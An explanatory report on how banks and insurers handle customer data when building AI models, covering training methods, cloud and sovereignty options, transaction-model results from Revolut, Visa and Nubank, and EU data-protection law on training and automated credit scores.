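# Data privacy, cloud reluctance and the training of AI models in banks and insurers

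## The data banks and insurers hold, and the ways an AI system can use them

Banks and insurers keep detailed records about their customers because they need them to do business. A bank has to know what is in an account and whether a borrower is repaying, and an insurer has to know what it covers and what it has already paid. Many institutions now want to use artificial intelligence (AI) with these records to spot fraud, judge credit, answer customers or sort claims. Such an AI system is built around a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of internal numbers called parameters.

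Storing data in a cloud, sending it to an outside model and training a model on it are different acts that are often confused. Storing data in a cloud means keeping it on rented computers. Sending data to an outside model means that another company's system reads it and returns an answer. Training a model on data means adjusting the model's parameters to fit the data, and the parameters can retain some of the content. A bank can do any of these without the others. It may have kept its ledgers in a rented data centre for ten years without training a model on them, or it may train models on its own premises without using a cloud.

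### The records

Account and card transactions are the most numerous records. Each card payment produces a short entry with the time, amount, merchant, a code for the merchant's trade and a line of description. A single entry reveals little, but a year of them shows a salary, rent, regular visits to a pharmacy and perhaps a donation to a church. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes the data that Revolut, a digital bank, used for its own model. The data cover 24 billion events from 26 million user records in 111 countries over 25 months, or roughly 900 events a person. The events include payments, movements through the app, trades and service messages, and a profile adds the customer's plan, region and balance band.

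A credit application contains what the customer declares about income, employer and existing debts, and the repayment record later shows the outcome. Together they are far more useful for building a model than either is alone, but the bank never learns how the people it refused would have behaved. *Toward Structured Financial Foundation Models* (Raman, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that credit limits and similar controls alter what happens next, so an institution's history reflects its own decision rules as well as its customers.

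Call transcripts and emails are free text, so they can contain any kind of information. A customer who asks to delay a payment may mention a divorce or a medical diagnosis, and may name other people. Software can find an account number in a transcript fairly easily, but it has more trouble recognising a story that would let a neighbour identify the caller.

An insurance claim file contains the policy, the customer's account of the loss, photographs, repair estimates, the handler's notes, letters from lawyers and payment records. Much of it can concern people who never dealt with the insurer, such as the other driver in a collision. The file includes medical notes when someone is hurt, and life and health insurers may also ask for them when a person applies for cover. Driving data come from a phone app or a device in the car that logs speed, braking, time and position, and the positions show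 where the driver sleeps and works.

Institutions commonly remove names before they build a model, but the remaining data is often pseudonymised, meaning that codes replace the names and someone with the key can link the records back to people. *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025), a report by the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, the banking supervisor, covers trials in which ten banks tested 15 uses of AI. In one method it describes, the bank replaces each account number with a random code and keeps the list of matches in a separate vault. Anonymous data, by contrast, cannot be linked to a person by any means reasonably likely to be used. Practitioners do not always distinguish between the two terms. Ostroukhov and colleagues call each Revolut history pseudonymised and, a few lines later, call all the data fully anonymised.

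### Pre-training, fine-tuning, retrieval and prompting

Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data and not for any single task. Revolut's researchers hid random pieces of customers' event histories, such as a merchant code, and had the model guess each missing piece from the rest. When it guessed wrong, its parameters were corrected slightly. Nobody has to label the data by hand, so the model can train on entire histories. The result is a foundation model, which its owner can adapt to many tasks. A foundation model trained on payment and account events instead of ordinary text is called a transaction model. *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on lending to businesses, lists Nubank, Visa and Featurespace as companies that have built other transaction models.

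Financial language models usually use more than 100 billion tokens of data, according to *Advancing Financial Engineering with Foundation Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025). A token is a small unit of model input, such as a fragment of a word or one field of a record. Revolut's events came to 207 billion tokens.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific dataset. The data often includes the right answers, such as past loan applications marked as repaid or defaulted, or closed claims with their settlement amounts. The recent language models that Chen and colleagues surveyed were typically fine-tuned on 30,000 to 150,000 examples, though one performed satisfactorily with 1,335 expert-written examples.

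A common shortcut, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original parameters unchanged and learns a correction to them. Suppose one layer of the model is a grid W with d rows and k columns. The engineers train two smaller grids, B (d by r) and A (r by k), and the layer computes with W + BA. If d and k are 1,024 and r is 16, they train about 33,000 numbers, or 3% of the roughly 1.05 million in W. Ostroukhov and colleagues fine-tuned 2 to 4% of their model's parameters, and one bank in the Hong Kong trials lost less than 3% in accuracy compared with full fine-tuning. The method also helps the bank control its data, because whatever the model learned from the fine-tuning examples sits in the small add-on, which the bank can store separately or delete as long as nobody has merged it into the main model.

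Retrieval does not change the model's parameters. The institution splits its documents into passages, converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores the results in an index. When someone asks a question, software finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's and adds them to the model's input. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority gives the example of a long loan agreement, which a bank would split by clause rather than after a fixed number of characters. The index is another copy of the documents and needs the same protection as the originals. If the bank deletes a passage, the system can no longer retrieve it from the index, whereas there is no equally simple way to delete information from a trained model.

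Prompting is the simplest method. The user gives the model an instruction and the relevant facts, sometimes with a few worked examples, and the model answers without further training. The Hong Kong banks generally found that prompting alone did not give consistently good results, so they combined it with retrieval or fine-tuning.

### Where the computing runs

On-premises computing uses machines that the institution controls, usually in its own data centre. Established banks and insurers still rely on this or on local clouds more than young financial-technology firms do (39% versus 23%), according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026).

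A private cloud need not be on an organisation's own premises, though people often assume it is. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), which became the standard reference, defines a private cloud as infrastructure for the exclusive use of one organisation, which a third party may own, run and house elsewhere. In a public cloud, the provider shares machines on its own premises among many customers. Customers can often choose a country or a data centre but generally do not know exactly which machines hold their data.

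A sovereign cloud is a service designed to keep data and control within one country or region. Services achieve this to different degrees. For its own purchasing, the European Commission grades providers from 0 to 4 on eight objectives, and a provider's overall grade is its lowest on any of them. Under the Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*, level 2 requires local storage and full control of the data, including encryption, while level 3 requires that non-EU law cannot apply. Level 4 allows no critical dependency outside the EU, and the Commission concedes that reliance on foreign chips and hardware makes this level of little use today.

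The last option is the model company's own service, which customers reach over the internet. The contract then governs what happens to their data. OpenAI does not train on what business customers send through its programming interface unless they opt in. By default it keeps logs for up to 30 days, and it keeps files that customers upload for fine-tuning until they delete them. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic also needs express permission to train on retained data, but it requires 30 days' retention for its newest models.

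Fine-tuning on such a service may not remain available. OpenAI began phasing out its self-serve fine-tuning in May 2026, and the last day for new training jobs is 6 January 2027, according to a notice that a customer posted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*.

These places overlap, because cloud providers also host other companies' models. Amazon is the processor of a bank's data if the bank uses Anthropic's models through Amazon Bedrock, but Anthropic is the processor if the bank uses them through the Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon's cloud business. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* states that model makers cannot enter the accounts where their models run. For certain models, however, AWS requires a setting that lets it keep customers' data and share it with the maker.

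### One loan application and one injury claim

Each cell below shows what leaves the institution, which outsider could read it, and whether traces of it may remain in the model. "Private cloud" here means a cloud that a third party runs on its own site.

| Place | Pre-training | Fine-tuning | Retrieval | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-premises | Nothing; no outsider; traces | Nothing; no outsider; traces | Nothing; no outsider; none | Nothing; no outsider; none |
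| Private cloud | Whole histories; operator; traces | Chosen examples; operator; traces | Index and question; operator; none | Question and attached records; operator; none |
| Public cloud | Whole histories; cloud provider; traces | Chosen examples; cloud provider; traces | Index and question; cloud provider, sometimes model maker; none | Question and attached records; cloud provider, sometimes model maker; none |
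| Sovereign cloud | Whole histories; local operator; traces | Chosen examples; local operator; traces | Index and question; local operator; none | Question and attached records; local operator; none |
| Model company's service | Whole histories, by special agreement; model company; traces | Chosen examples; model company; traces | Question and retrieved passages; model company; none | Question and attached records; model company; none |

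Ms Tang, a fictional applicant in the Hong Kong Monetary Authority's examples, wants to borrow HK$200,000 against a property worth HK$1,000,000. The bank lends up to 60% of a property's value, so her ratio of 20% passes that test. If a loan officer asks a model on the bank's own machines about her application, her data stays inside the bank. If the officer uses a model company's service, the prompt sends that company her figures, along with her name if the officer forgot to remove it, and the company may keep them in a log for 30 days. Retrieval could add the relevant clause of the bank's lending policy to the prompt, and that clause contains no customer data. None of this changes the model. Her data becomes part of a model's training only if the bank later adds her application and repayment record to a set of fine-tuning examples, or includes her payment history with other customers' in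 pre-training.

An injury claim is harder to handle because the model needs to read the sensitive part. Suppose a driver claims for a neck injury after a collision, and the file holds a doctor's notes, physiotherapy bills, a recorded call and the other driver's statement. A handler who asks for a summary has to put most of that into the prompt. If the handler also wants similar past claims for comparison, retrieval sends passages from other people's medical files to wherever the model runs. Moving the work to a sovereign cloud would change who operates the machines, and perhaps which courts could demand the file, but the prompt would still contain the same information. If the insurer fine-tunes a model on closed claims, the model may retain traces of the notes after the claim is over.

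### Privacy, confidentiality, residency and sovereignty

Privacy concerns customers' rights over information about them, such as a right to object to how it is used. Confidentiality is the institution's duty to keep its customers' affairs secret, and it protects companies as well as people. A bank may have to keep a factory's loan file secret even if the file contains nothing about anyone's private life. A bank may also infringe its customers' privacy without disclosing anything to outsiders, for example if it uses its own machines to train a marketing model on their card payments.

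Data residency depends on where data are processed as well as where they are stored. OpenAI offers to store customers' content in Canada, Japan or the United Kingdom, among other places, but it may still process content stored in those three countries elsewhere. Encryption alone does not fully protect that content. The Government of Canada's *Data Sovereignty and Public Cloud* pointed out in 2018 that a cloud application normally has to decrypt data before it can work on them, which leaves a readable copy on the provider's machines for a time.

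Data sovereignty concerns whose law applies to the data and who controls it. The Government of Canada warned in the same paper that a provider with foreign operations could receive a foreign court order for data held in Canada, in some cases without Canada being told. A later government paper adds that even using a Canadian supplier does not guarantee protection from foreign jurisdiction, according to a news report on the website of a Canadian privacy association (FIPA's *Data stored in Canada can be subject to foreign courts*). ITIF, a US think tank, objects to the term itself. Its *From Sovereignty to Control* (2026) argues that official usage combines the questions of who can access data, who administers the systems, which legal demands a provider may face and whether service can continue, and that governments should address them separately. Separating these questions is useful for a bank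 too, because any one contract clause or technical measure tends to settle only one of them.

Behind all of this is a conflict between training predictive models and protecting customers' data. A model that predicts default has to learn from past defaults, which are uncommon. If one borrower in a hundred defaults, 10,000 loan files hold about 100 examples, and far fewer for any unusual kind of borrower. The model's builders therefore want many customers' records over many years, if possible from more than one institution. But the duties owed to those customers favour using few records, showing them to few people and keeping them inside the institution. Raman and colleagues, who work at JPMorgan, write that the records may be vast, but they are too sensitive and too restricted by permissions to be pooled indiscriminately, and evidence about the outcomes that matter stays sparse. They propose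 that the restrictions follow the data into the model, so that each saved version carries a note of its sources and the uses those sources permit.

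## What private financial records add to a model

How much a bank loses by keeping customer records out of a model depends on the task. A model that summarises contracts can learn most of what it needs from public text, but one that predicts default needs records of past defaults, which sit in lenders' own files. The most detailed public evidence comes from Revolut, the card network Visa and the Brazilian digital bank Nubank, which have each described a transaction model and compared it with systems they already had. All three companies evaluated their own models, and outsiders cannot repeat the tests without the records.

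### How Revolut built PRAGMA

In April 2026, Revolut published PRAGMA, a model it trained on 26 million user records. Ostroukhov and colleagues represent every field of an event in those records by a key, a value and a time. Writing each event out as text would be simpler, but field names would use up several tokens every time, and a number such as 1,250 would break into digit fragments that hide its size.

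Suppose a customer pays €42 at a restaurant on a Friday evening. The key for the value 42 is "Amount", one of about 60 keys. The value becomes a token for a range based on the percentiles of the training data, so the token shows how large the payment is compared with others. The merchant code becomes a single token, and the free-text description is split into word fragments. About 28,000 tokens cover all the possible values.

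The model receives the time of each event in two forms. The first is the number of seconds, t, between the event and the customer's latest one, compressed to 8 × ln(1 + t/8). A minute becomes 17, a day 74 and a year 121. This keeps recent events finely spaced without giving old ones very large values. The second is the hour, day of the week and day of the month, which help the model recognise a salary that arrives on the 25th.

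One part of the network condenses each event into a list of numbers, another does the same for the customer's profile, and a third processes the results together as a history. During pre-training the researchers hid 15% of tokens, 10% of whole events, and every value for 10% of keys. The merchant code gives a strong clue to the amount of the restaurant payment if only the amount is hidden, but if the whole payment is hidden, the model has to infer it from what the customer did before and afterwards.

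The researchers then adapted PRAGMA to particular jobs in two ways. The quicker one leaves the model unchanged and fits a linear formula to the list of numbers it produces for each customer, which takes a couple of minutes. The other, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), trains only a small correction to the model. Revolut usually set the correction's inner dimension, r, to 8, and the training took between 12 hours and a few days.

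### What Revolut gained

Revolut reports its credit results with two measures. One is ROC-AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

PR-AUC averages a model's precision over all levels of recall. Precision is the share of flagged borrowers who default, and recall is the share of all defaulters whom the model flags. Flagging more people raises recall but usually lowers precision. Random guessing scores roughly the default rate, or 0.02 if two borrowers in a hundred default. PR-AUC is therefore sensitive to improvements in predicting rare outcomes, and a low starting score makes a large percentage gain easier.

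The table gives the change from Revolut's earlier task-specific models, for three sizes of PRAGMA adapted with LoRA.

| Task | Measure | 10 million parameters | 100 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | PR-AUC | +70.3% | +98.0% | +130.2% |
| Credit scoring | ROC-AUC | +6.2% | +10.1% | +12.4% |
| External fraud | Precision | +0.3% | +12.3% | +16.7% |
| External fraud | Recall | +33.4% | +66.4% | +64.7% |
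| Lifetime value | PR-AUC | −1.2% | +0.3% | +1.8% |
| Lifetime value | ROC-AUC | −0.8% | +0.9% | +2.6% |

Lifetime value here means whether a customer will be profitable. Customers in that test often had only a couple of weeks of history, which may explain why a model built for long histories gained so little.

Revolut withheld the absolute scores as commercially sensitive, so outsiders cannot tell whether PRAGMA replaced a strong credit model or a weak one. Since PR-AUC cannot exceed 1, a gain of 130.2% means that the old model scored at most 0.43. An old score of 0.40 would put PRAGMA at 0.92, which is close to perfect, but an old score of 0.05 would put it at 0.115, and most of the people it flagged would still be good payers.

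Pre-training on all customers' histories explains only part of the gain. The researchers also trained the 100-million-parameter network from scratch on the labelled credit data alone, and the pre-trained version beat it by 13.0% in PR-AUC. The pre-trained version scored 98.0% higher than Revolut's old model, so the version trained from scratch must have scored about 75% higher (1.98 / 1.13 = 1.75). Most of the improvement therefore came from training a modern network on the event histories of borrowers whose outcomes Revolut already knew. Pre-training helped most where labelled examples were scarcest, raising PR-AUC by 18.6% in predicting who would open a reminder about an abandoned credit application.

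Another of Revolut's tests comes closer to showing how a ban on some of the data would affect a model. The researchers removed the customer profile from the smallest model and kept the events. The published gains from including the profile imply that removing it cuts fraud recall by 46%, fraud precision by 32% and credit PR-AUC by 24%, but lifetime-value scores by only about 2%. A rule that removes one type of record can therefore harm one bank team's results much more than another's.

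PRAGMA performed poorly at detecting money laundering, scoring 47.1% below the existing system on a measure that combines precision and recall. The existing system uses links between customers, whereas PRAGMA processes each customer's history in isolation, and Revolut already had enough labelled cases to train a specialised model. The comparison used the quick linear method rather than LoRA, so it may overstate the gap. Revolut now uses PRAGMA for other tasks, namely real-time risk assessment and product recommendations, according to Alves (2026), in *Revolut desafia banca tradicional com nova unidade dedicada de Inteligência Artificial*.

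### The price of the computing

Revolut trained the largest version on 32 Nvidia H100 chips for roughly two weeks, or about 10,750 chip-hours (32 chips × 24 hours × 14 days).

The price of a chip-hour varies widely. Akash Network, which sells computing, cites SemiAnalysis figures that put one-year H100 contracts at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise to a surge in demand from AI companies and their users. At $2.35, the PRAGMA run would cost about $25,000. At the $5.97 an hour that IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) gives for Amazon's prepaid blocks of H100 time, it would cost about $64,000. At Google's on-demand list price of about $11.06, from IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026), it would cost $119,000.

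These sums leave out salaries, data preparation and failed experiments, but even ten runs of the same size would cost at most about $1.2 million at the highest of those prices. Many companies could pay that, but very few could obtain two years of payments, app use and messages for 26 million people, which nobody sells on an open market.

Using a model can take more chip time than training it. Nubank scores its more than 100 million customers every day, which takes about five hours on 60 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. That is 109,500 chip-hours a year, ten times as many as PRAGMA's largest training run used.

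### Visa and Nubank

Visa sees card payments from many banks, but not the rest of a customer's account. *TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes a Visa model trained on a sample of about six billion transactions by 30 million cardholders between September 2020 and November 2022. The model separates facts that stay the same for a card, such as the issuing bank, from those that change with each purchase. It uses a card's past transactions to predict 16 attributes of the next one, along with two network signals about the current one. Visa has more than 150 million merchants, too many to score for every prediction, so during training the model only has to pick the right merchant from a random sample of about a thousand.

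TREASURE beat Visa's existing system by 111% on an undisclosed measure of how well it detects abnormal behaviour. A version trained only for detection beat the existing system by 96%, so learning to predict ordinary shopping also made the model better at detecting unusual payments. Visa obtained these results on past data and was still working towards full deployment.

Visa's test of scale is the most useful experiment for judging the value of data. The researchers trained versions of TREASURE on transactions from increasing numbers of cardholders and compared each with the deployed system. Performance kept rising with the volume of data. When they enlarged the model, the gains shrank and eventually levelled off. The result comes from one company's data and its own index, and the last point on the curve, for a dataset on the scale of a trillion, is an extrapolation. But it suggests that a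 competitor with fewer customers could not catch up simply by buying more chips. Visa could have trained on much more data, because it processes over 300 billion transactions a year and the sample was less than 1% of what it would handle in 26 months at that rate.

*TransactionGPT* (2025) describes a second Visa model that showed a similar pattern. It uses three connected networks, one for features designed by Visa's experts, one for the basic fields of a transaction and one for the sequence over time. Its results improved on every task with more training transactions. The three-network design did no better than a simpler two-network one on the smallest dataset, but outperformed it as the data grew. The best version beat Visa's production model by 22.5% at detecting anomalies, and the three-network design took only 480 chip-hours to train.

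Nubank's gains look much smaller. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) presents nuFormer, which processes a customer's transactions in order and learns to predict the next token. Special tokens represent each payment's direction, size range and date, so a payment takes about a quarter of the tokens it would need as plain text. Nubank then trains this network together with a second one that uses 291 conventional features, including credit bureau scores. Trained on 203 million rows, nuFormer raised ROC-AUC by 1.25% over the bank's production model in predicting whether a customer would be 65 days late on a payment six months later.

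Nubank's 1.25% gain would raise a score of 0.80, for example, to 0.81. Nubank says this is three times the improvement that a successful new model usually brings, and it now uses nuFormer for all customers in one of its markets. Other gains ranged from 1.81% for credit default in a second country to 7.54% for predicting income. Revolut's 12.4% gain in ROC-AUC is about ten times Nubank's, but the two banks defined default differently and started from different models. Nubank's starting model already used features developed over years from the same transactions.

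Both Nubank and Visa found that raw transaction histories were not enough on their own. In a smaller Nubank test, a model using only transactions ranked borrowers worse than one using only conventional features, and a model combining the two beat both. Versions of TransactionGPT without the expert features scored 87% to 90% below Visa's production model at detecting anomalies. A bank that is allowed to use its records for ordinary credit features, but not for pre-training, therefore keeps much of their value. It would lose far more if it couldn't use them in any model, but these comparisons don't measure that loss because every baseline already contained private data.

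More records do not always help. Nubank drew on three products and found that transactions from one of them could make predictions worse, because they took up space in the model's limited input that more informative payments could have filled. Revolut limited pre-training to 25 months of records, partly because older events may reflect products and habits that no longer exist.

### Rare events

Scale matters most when the outcome is rare. If one customer in a thousand suffers a certain kind of fraud each year, a bank with 50,000 customers will see 50 cases a year, while one with 26 million will see 26,000. The smaller bank would need 520 years to collect as many cases, and fraudsters change their methods much faster than that.

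Fifty cases are too few even to check whether a model works. If each bank sets aside a fifth of its cases for testing, the small bank has 10 test cases and the large one has 5,200. Suppose both have a model that catches 60% of fraud. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the catch rate and n is the number of test cases. This is about 30 percentage points for the small bank and 1.3 for the large one, so the small bank could not distinguish its model from one that catches 40%.

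The problem gets worse when fraud comes in several forms. A scheme that accounts for 2% of cases would give the small bank one example a year and the large bank 520. Insurers have the same problem with rare types of claims.

Outcomes also take time to arrive. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026), a paper on payment risk, notes that each new payment business normally has to gather its own fraud labels, and that delayed feedback slows this down. Nubank has to wait six months to learn whether a prediction about late payment was right, so it cannot train on the newest transactions.

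Pre-training eases this shortage because it needs no labels. A model can learn what ordinary spending looks like from everyone's history, then use the bank's few fraud cases to learn how fraud differs. The bank still needs many ordinary histories. Raman and colleagues also caution that a larger model may get better at common situations without correcting its errors on extreme ones. An average score can hide this, so the bank needs enough rare cases to test them separately.

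### Text

Language models have much less to gain from private records, because they already learn grammar, general knowledge and a good deal of finance from public text. The best-known attempt to build a financial language model from scratch was BloombergGPT, which the information company Bloomberg introduced in 2023. According to Chen and colleagues, it had 50 billion parameters and trained on 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion of general text.

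Later developers mostly took a cheaper route and continued training an open-weight general model. The makers of the Chinese financial model XuanYuan built one version on BLOOM, a general model, and the next, with less than half as many parameters, on Meta's newer Llama 3. This approach lets developers benefit from improvements in general models without repeating the first stage of training.

According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), fine-tuning on an institution's own documents now competes with retrieval, which has become the default way to answer questions about company documents. If the search finds the wrong passage, the model will quote it. But retrieval suits facts that change, such as a balance or the current terms of a policy, because the institution can update the document without retraining the model.

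*FinTradeBench* (2026), a set of financial analysis tests, favours retrieval for this reason. In one comparison, a model fine-tuned to read series of numbers scored 1.09 points lower on a rating scale than a general model that received forecasts from a separate tool. This result supports giving a strong general model good inputs, although the test did not involve private text.

A small experiment in *CRMA* (2026) points partly the other way. It compared a model of only 1.1 billion parameters, fine-tuned on people's personal notes, with Google's much stronger Gemini 2.0 Flash, which received three retrieved passages for each question. The small model did better on questions that required combining ideas from the notes, including all ten such questions in one collection. The experiment gives a bank little basis for choosing between fine-tuning and retrieval, because it used only 150 questions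 and newer models have since overtaken Gemini 2.0 Flash. It does show a plausible use for fine-tuning, since three passages may not contain an idea spread across hundreds of notes.

General language models are less useful as replacements for transaction models. When Visa fine-tuned several to predict the type of merchant a customer would visit next, the best of them, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, did worse than a version of TransactionGPT with 56 million parameters and took 300 times as long per prediction. Llama 2 dates from 2023, but Nubank got a similar result with the newer Qwen3. Qwen3 read transactions as text, and only 24 fitted into the space that held 81 in Nubank's own format. When Braithwaite and colleagues restricted Nubank's model to about as many transactions, it performed about as well as Qwen3, which suggests that Qwen3's general knowledge had not made up for the shorter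 history.

Combining the two sources improved Revolut's credit scoring. When Revolut added a pre-trained language model to interpret payment descriptions, PR-AUC rose by a further 16.1%, though product recommendations got worse. General language knowledge can also reduce the amount of private data a model needs. *CADENCE* describes a lender's model that predicts when a business's recurring payments will next arrive. It trained on 47 million transactions, about one five-hundredth of Revolut's events, in about 30 chip-hours. That was enough because a language model had already labelled the transactions, so the forecaster did not have to learn, for example, that a certain company handles payrolls. In a test on past loan applications, the forecasts would have let the lender approve 18.2% more applications at the same loss rate. Forecasting payments is a much narrower task than PRAGMA's, and the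 lender still needed its customers' bank records to learn when their payments recur.

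## When the law allows customer data to be used for training

A bank needs a legal justification for training a model on its customers' records, even if it does so on its own servers with no outside company involved. In the EU the main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers almost anything an organisation does with personal data, including training. Its duties fall mainly on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Here the controller is usually the bank or insurer.

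A lawyer reviewing a training project first asks whether the records are personal data. If they are, the lawyer then asks which legal basis covers their use, whether training fits the purpose for which the institution collected them, whether they include specially protected information such as health data, and what happens when a customer objects or asks for erasure. Bank secrecy rules and limits on sending data abroad apply separately.

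### Personal data and coded data

Personal data means any information about a person who can be identified by means reasonably likely to be used. Removing names rarely takes a payment history outside that definition. In a 2015 paper in *Science*, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied three months of card payments by 1.1 million people. Knowing the shop and day of four purchases was enough to single out 90% of them. *Decoupling Identity from Utility* (2026), by Ibikunle, Farnan and colleagues at the US bank Capital One, also concludes that traditional anonymisation gives limited protection. The paper promotes an alternative, but it bases this conclusion on older research by others.

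In September 2025, the EU Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that data with codes in place of names might not count as personal data for a recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte in coded form, and only the Board could match the codes to people. The same dataset can therefore be personal data for one organisation and not for another, as the law firm Legance (2026) explains.

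The ruling helps the sender much less. The Court took the Board's position, not the recipient's, when it assessed the duty to tell people who would receive their data, and the Board could identify those people. A bank that gives coded payment histories to a model developer is likewise handling personal data and needs a legal basis for sharing them. The GDPR may not apply to the developer, but only if it cannot identify customers from histories as distinctive as those de Montjoye studied. The ruling makes no difference to a bank that trains the model itself and keeps the key to the codes.

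### The legal basis

The GDPR offers six legal bases, and several are hard to use for training. Consent has to be freely given, and customers can withdraw it. Those who agree may also differ from those who refuse, which would skew the model. A contract justifies only the processing needed to perform it, and a bank can run a current account without training a model. A legal obligation sometimes supports the use of customer data. EU capital rules require a bank that uses its own estimates of default to draw on at least five years of history, but they do not require the use of every card payment.

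That leaves legitimate interest as the usual candidate. The EU's national data protection authorities coordinate through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), whose *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains how they should apply this basis to AI. The institution has to pass three tests and document its reasoning.

First, the bank or insurer must have an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real at the time. Making fewer bad personal loans would probably qualify, but looking for possible uses of the data probably would not.

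Second, the processing must be necessary, meaning that it serves the interest and there is no less intrusive way to do so. The amount of data used is part of this test. Nubank's conventional features already captured much of the value in its payment histories, so a bank in a similar position would need figures to show that raw transactions add enough to justify using them.

The third test weighs the institution's interest against the customer's interests and rights. Authorities look at the kind of data, the possible consequences and what customers could reasonably expect. People generally expect a bank to check payments for fraud, but few would expect it to use their data to train a model for sale to other lenders. If the balance goes against the institution, it can add protections, such as letting customers opt out unconditionally before training begins. Measures that the GDPR already requires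 do not count as additional protections.

### The original purpose

Under the GDPR, an institution must collect data for a specific purpose and may not later use them in a way that is incompatible with it. Compatibility depends on the link between the old and new purposes, the relationship in which the institution collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the consequences for the customer and the safeguards. If a bank collects payment data to run an account, fraud detection is close to that purpose, credit scoring for a customer who has asked for a loan is somewhat further from it, and advertising is further still.

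This is difficult for a transaction model, because its owner pre-trains it before settling all its uses. Revolut's PRAGMA, for example, uses the same pre-training for risk assessment and product recommendations. The EDPB accepts that developers may not know every use at the start, but it expects them to state the model's type, its expected functions and whether they intend to use it internally or sell it. A bank could list credit, fraud and recommendations at the outset and assess each one, rather than state a purpose such as "improving our services with AI", which would give an authority very little to assess.

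### Health and other special categories

The GDPR bans the use of data about health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade-union membership and a few other matters unless one of ten exceptions applies. Legitimate interest is not one of them, so a project can pass all three tests above and still be unlawful. The exceptions include explicit consent and processing necessary for legal claims. Some others depend on national law.

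In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court held that if an organisation collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them when collecting them, the ban covers the whole set even if only one item is sensitive. Payments can also reveal sensitive facts, and in its 2020 guidelines on payment services the EDPB gave the examples of donations to churches and political parties. On a strict reading, the ban could reach most current accounts, since most people eventually pay a clinic, a church or a union. A bank can reduce the risk by removing those payments or replacing the merchant's name with a broader category, though this makes the model somewhat less effective.

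### Objections and erasure

Customers can object to processing that is based on legitimate interest, for reasons related to their own situation. The institution must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that outweigh theirs. If the purpose is direct marketing, it must always stop.

A customer whose objection succeeds can also ask for erasure, although a bank may have to keep some records under other laws. It might keep a payment in its ledger to comply with anti-money-laundering rules but leave it out of the next training set. Removing a row before training is easy, but after training, whether the erasure request also applies to the model depends on whether the model itself contains personal data.

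### When a model counts as anonymous

Information about people can remain "absorbed" in a trained model's parameters, so the EDPB rejects, as a general rule, some developers' argument that a model contains only numbers and therefore no personal data. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model. The likelihood that the model's answers could reveal such data, whether or not the user was trying to obtain them, must also be insignificant. A model would therefore fail if it revealed one distinctive borrower's history, even if it protected a million other customers.

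Authorities have to consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people. They may expect less testing of a credit model that only employees can reach than of a model anyone can download. They can also consider how well the model withstood attacks, how the developer selected and reduced the data, and whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the result. Passing a test shows only that the model resists the attacks in that test. If the developer's documents do not support its claim of anonymity, an authority may find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

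The EDPB describes three situations in which a developer has trained a model unlawfully:

- If the model retains personal data and the developer goes on using it, authorities decide case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful too.
- If another organisation uses such a model, authorities ask whether it made appropriate checks. A bank buying a credit model should therefore find out where the training data came from and whether a court or authority has found a breach.
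- If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the original breach does not make that use unlawful. The GDPR still applies to any new customer data that the bank puts in.

A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* lists fines, temporary limits and erasure of the data among the remedies. The EDPB also envisages an order to delete the model if the unlawful part of the data cannot be erased and the order would be proportionate. The US Federal Trade Commission imposed a similar order in 2021, when it made the photo-app company Everalbum delete face-recognition models. Deletion could cost a bank far more than the computing used to train the model, because the bank would have to replace the model in every decision that relied on it.

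### Automated scores

Even if a bank has trained a credit-scoring model lawfully, Article 22 of the GDPR may limit how it uses the scores. The article restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. SCHUFA, the German credit agency in the case, had argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions.

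A lender therefore cannot avoid Article 22 by buying scores from another company or by having an employee approve every result without considering it. It needs an exception, such as necessity for the contract, authorisation by law or explicit consent. If it relies on contract or consent, customers must be able to contest the decision and have a person review it.

### The dispute over uncertainty, and the Digital Omnibus

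Business groups complain that these rules are too hard to predict, and the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, argues that the GDPR has become harder to apply and its enforcement less predictable. Opinion 28/2024 gives this complaint some support. In it, the EDPB lists many factors that authorities may consider when they judge anonymity. It adds that the presence or absence of any of them is not conclusive, so a bank could adopt every measure on the list and still be unsure of the outcome.

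In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. Under one change, data would not count as personal for an organisation merely because someone else could identify the people concerned. Another would expressly recognise legitimate interest as a basis for AI training.

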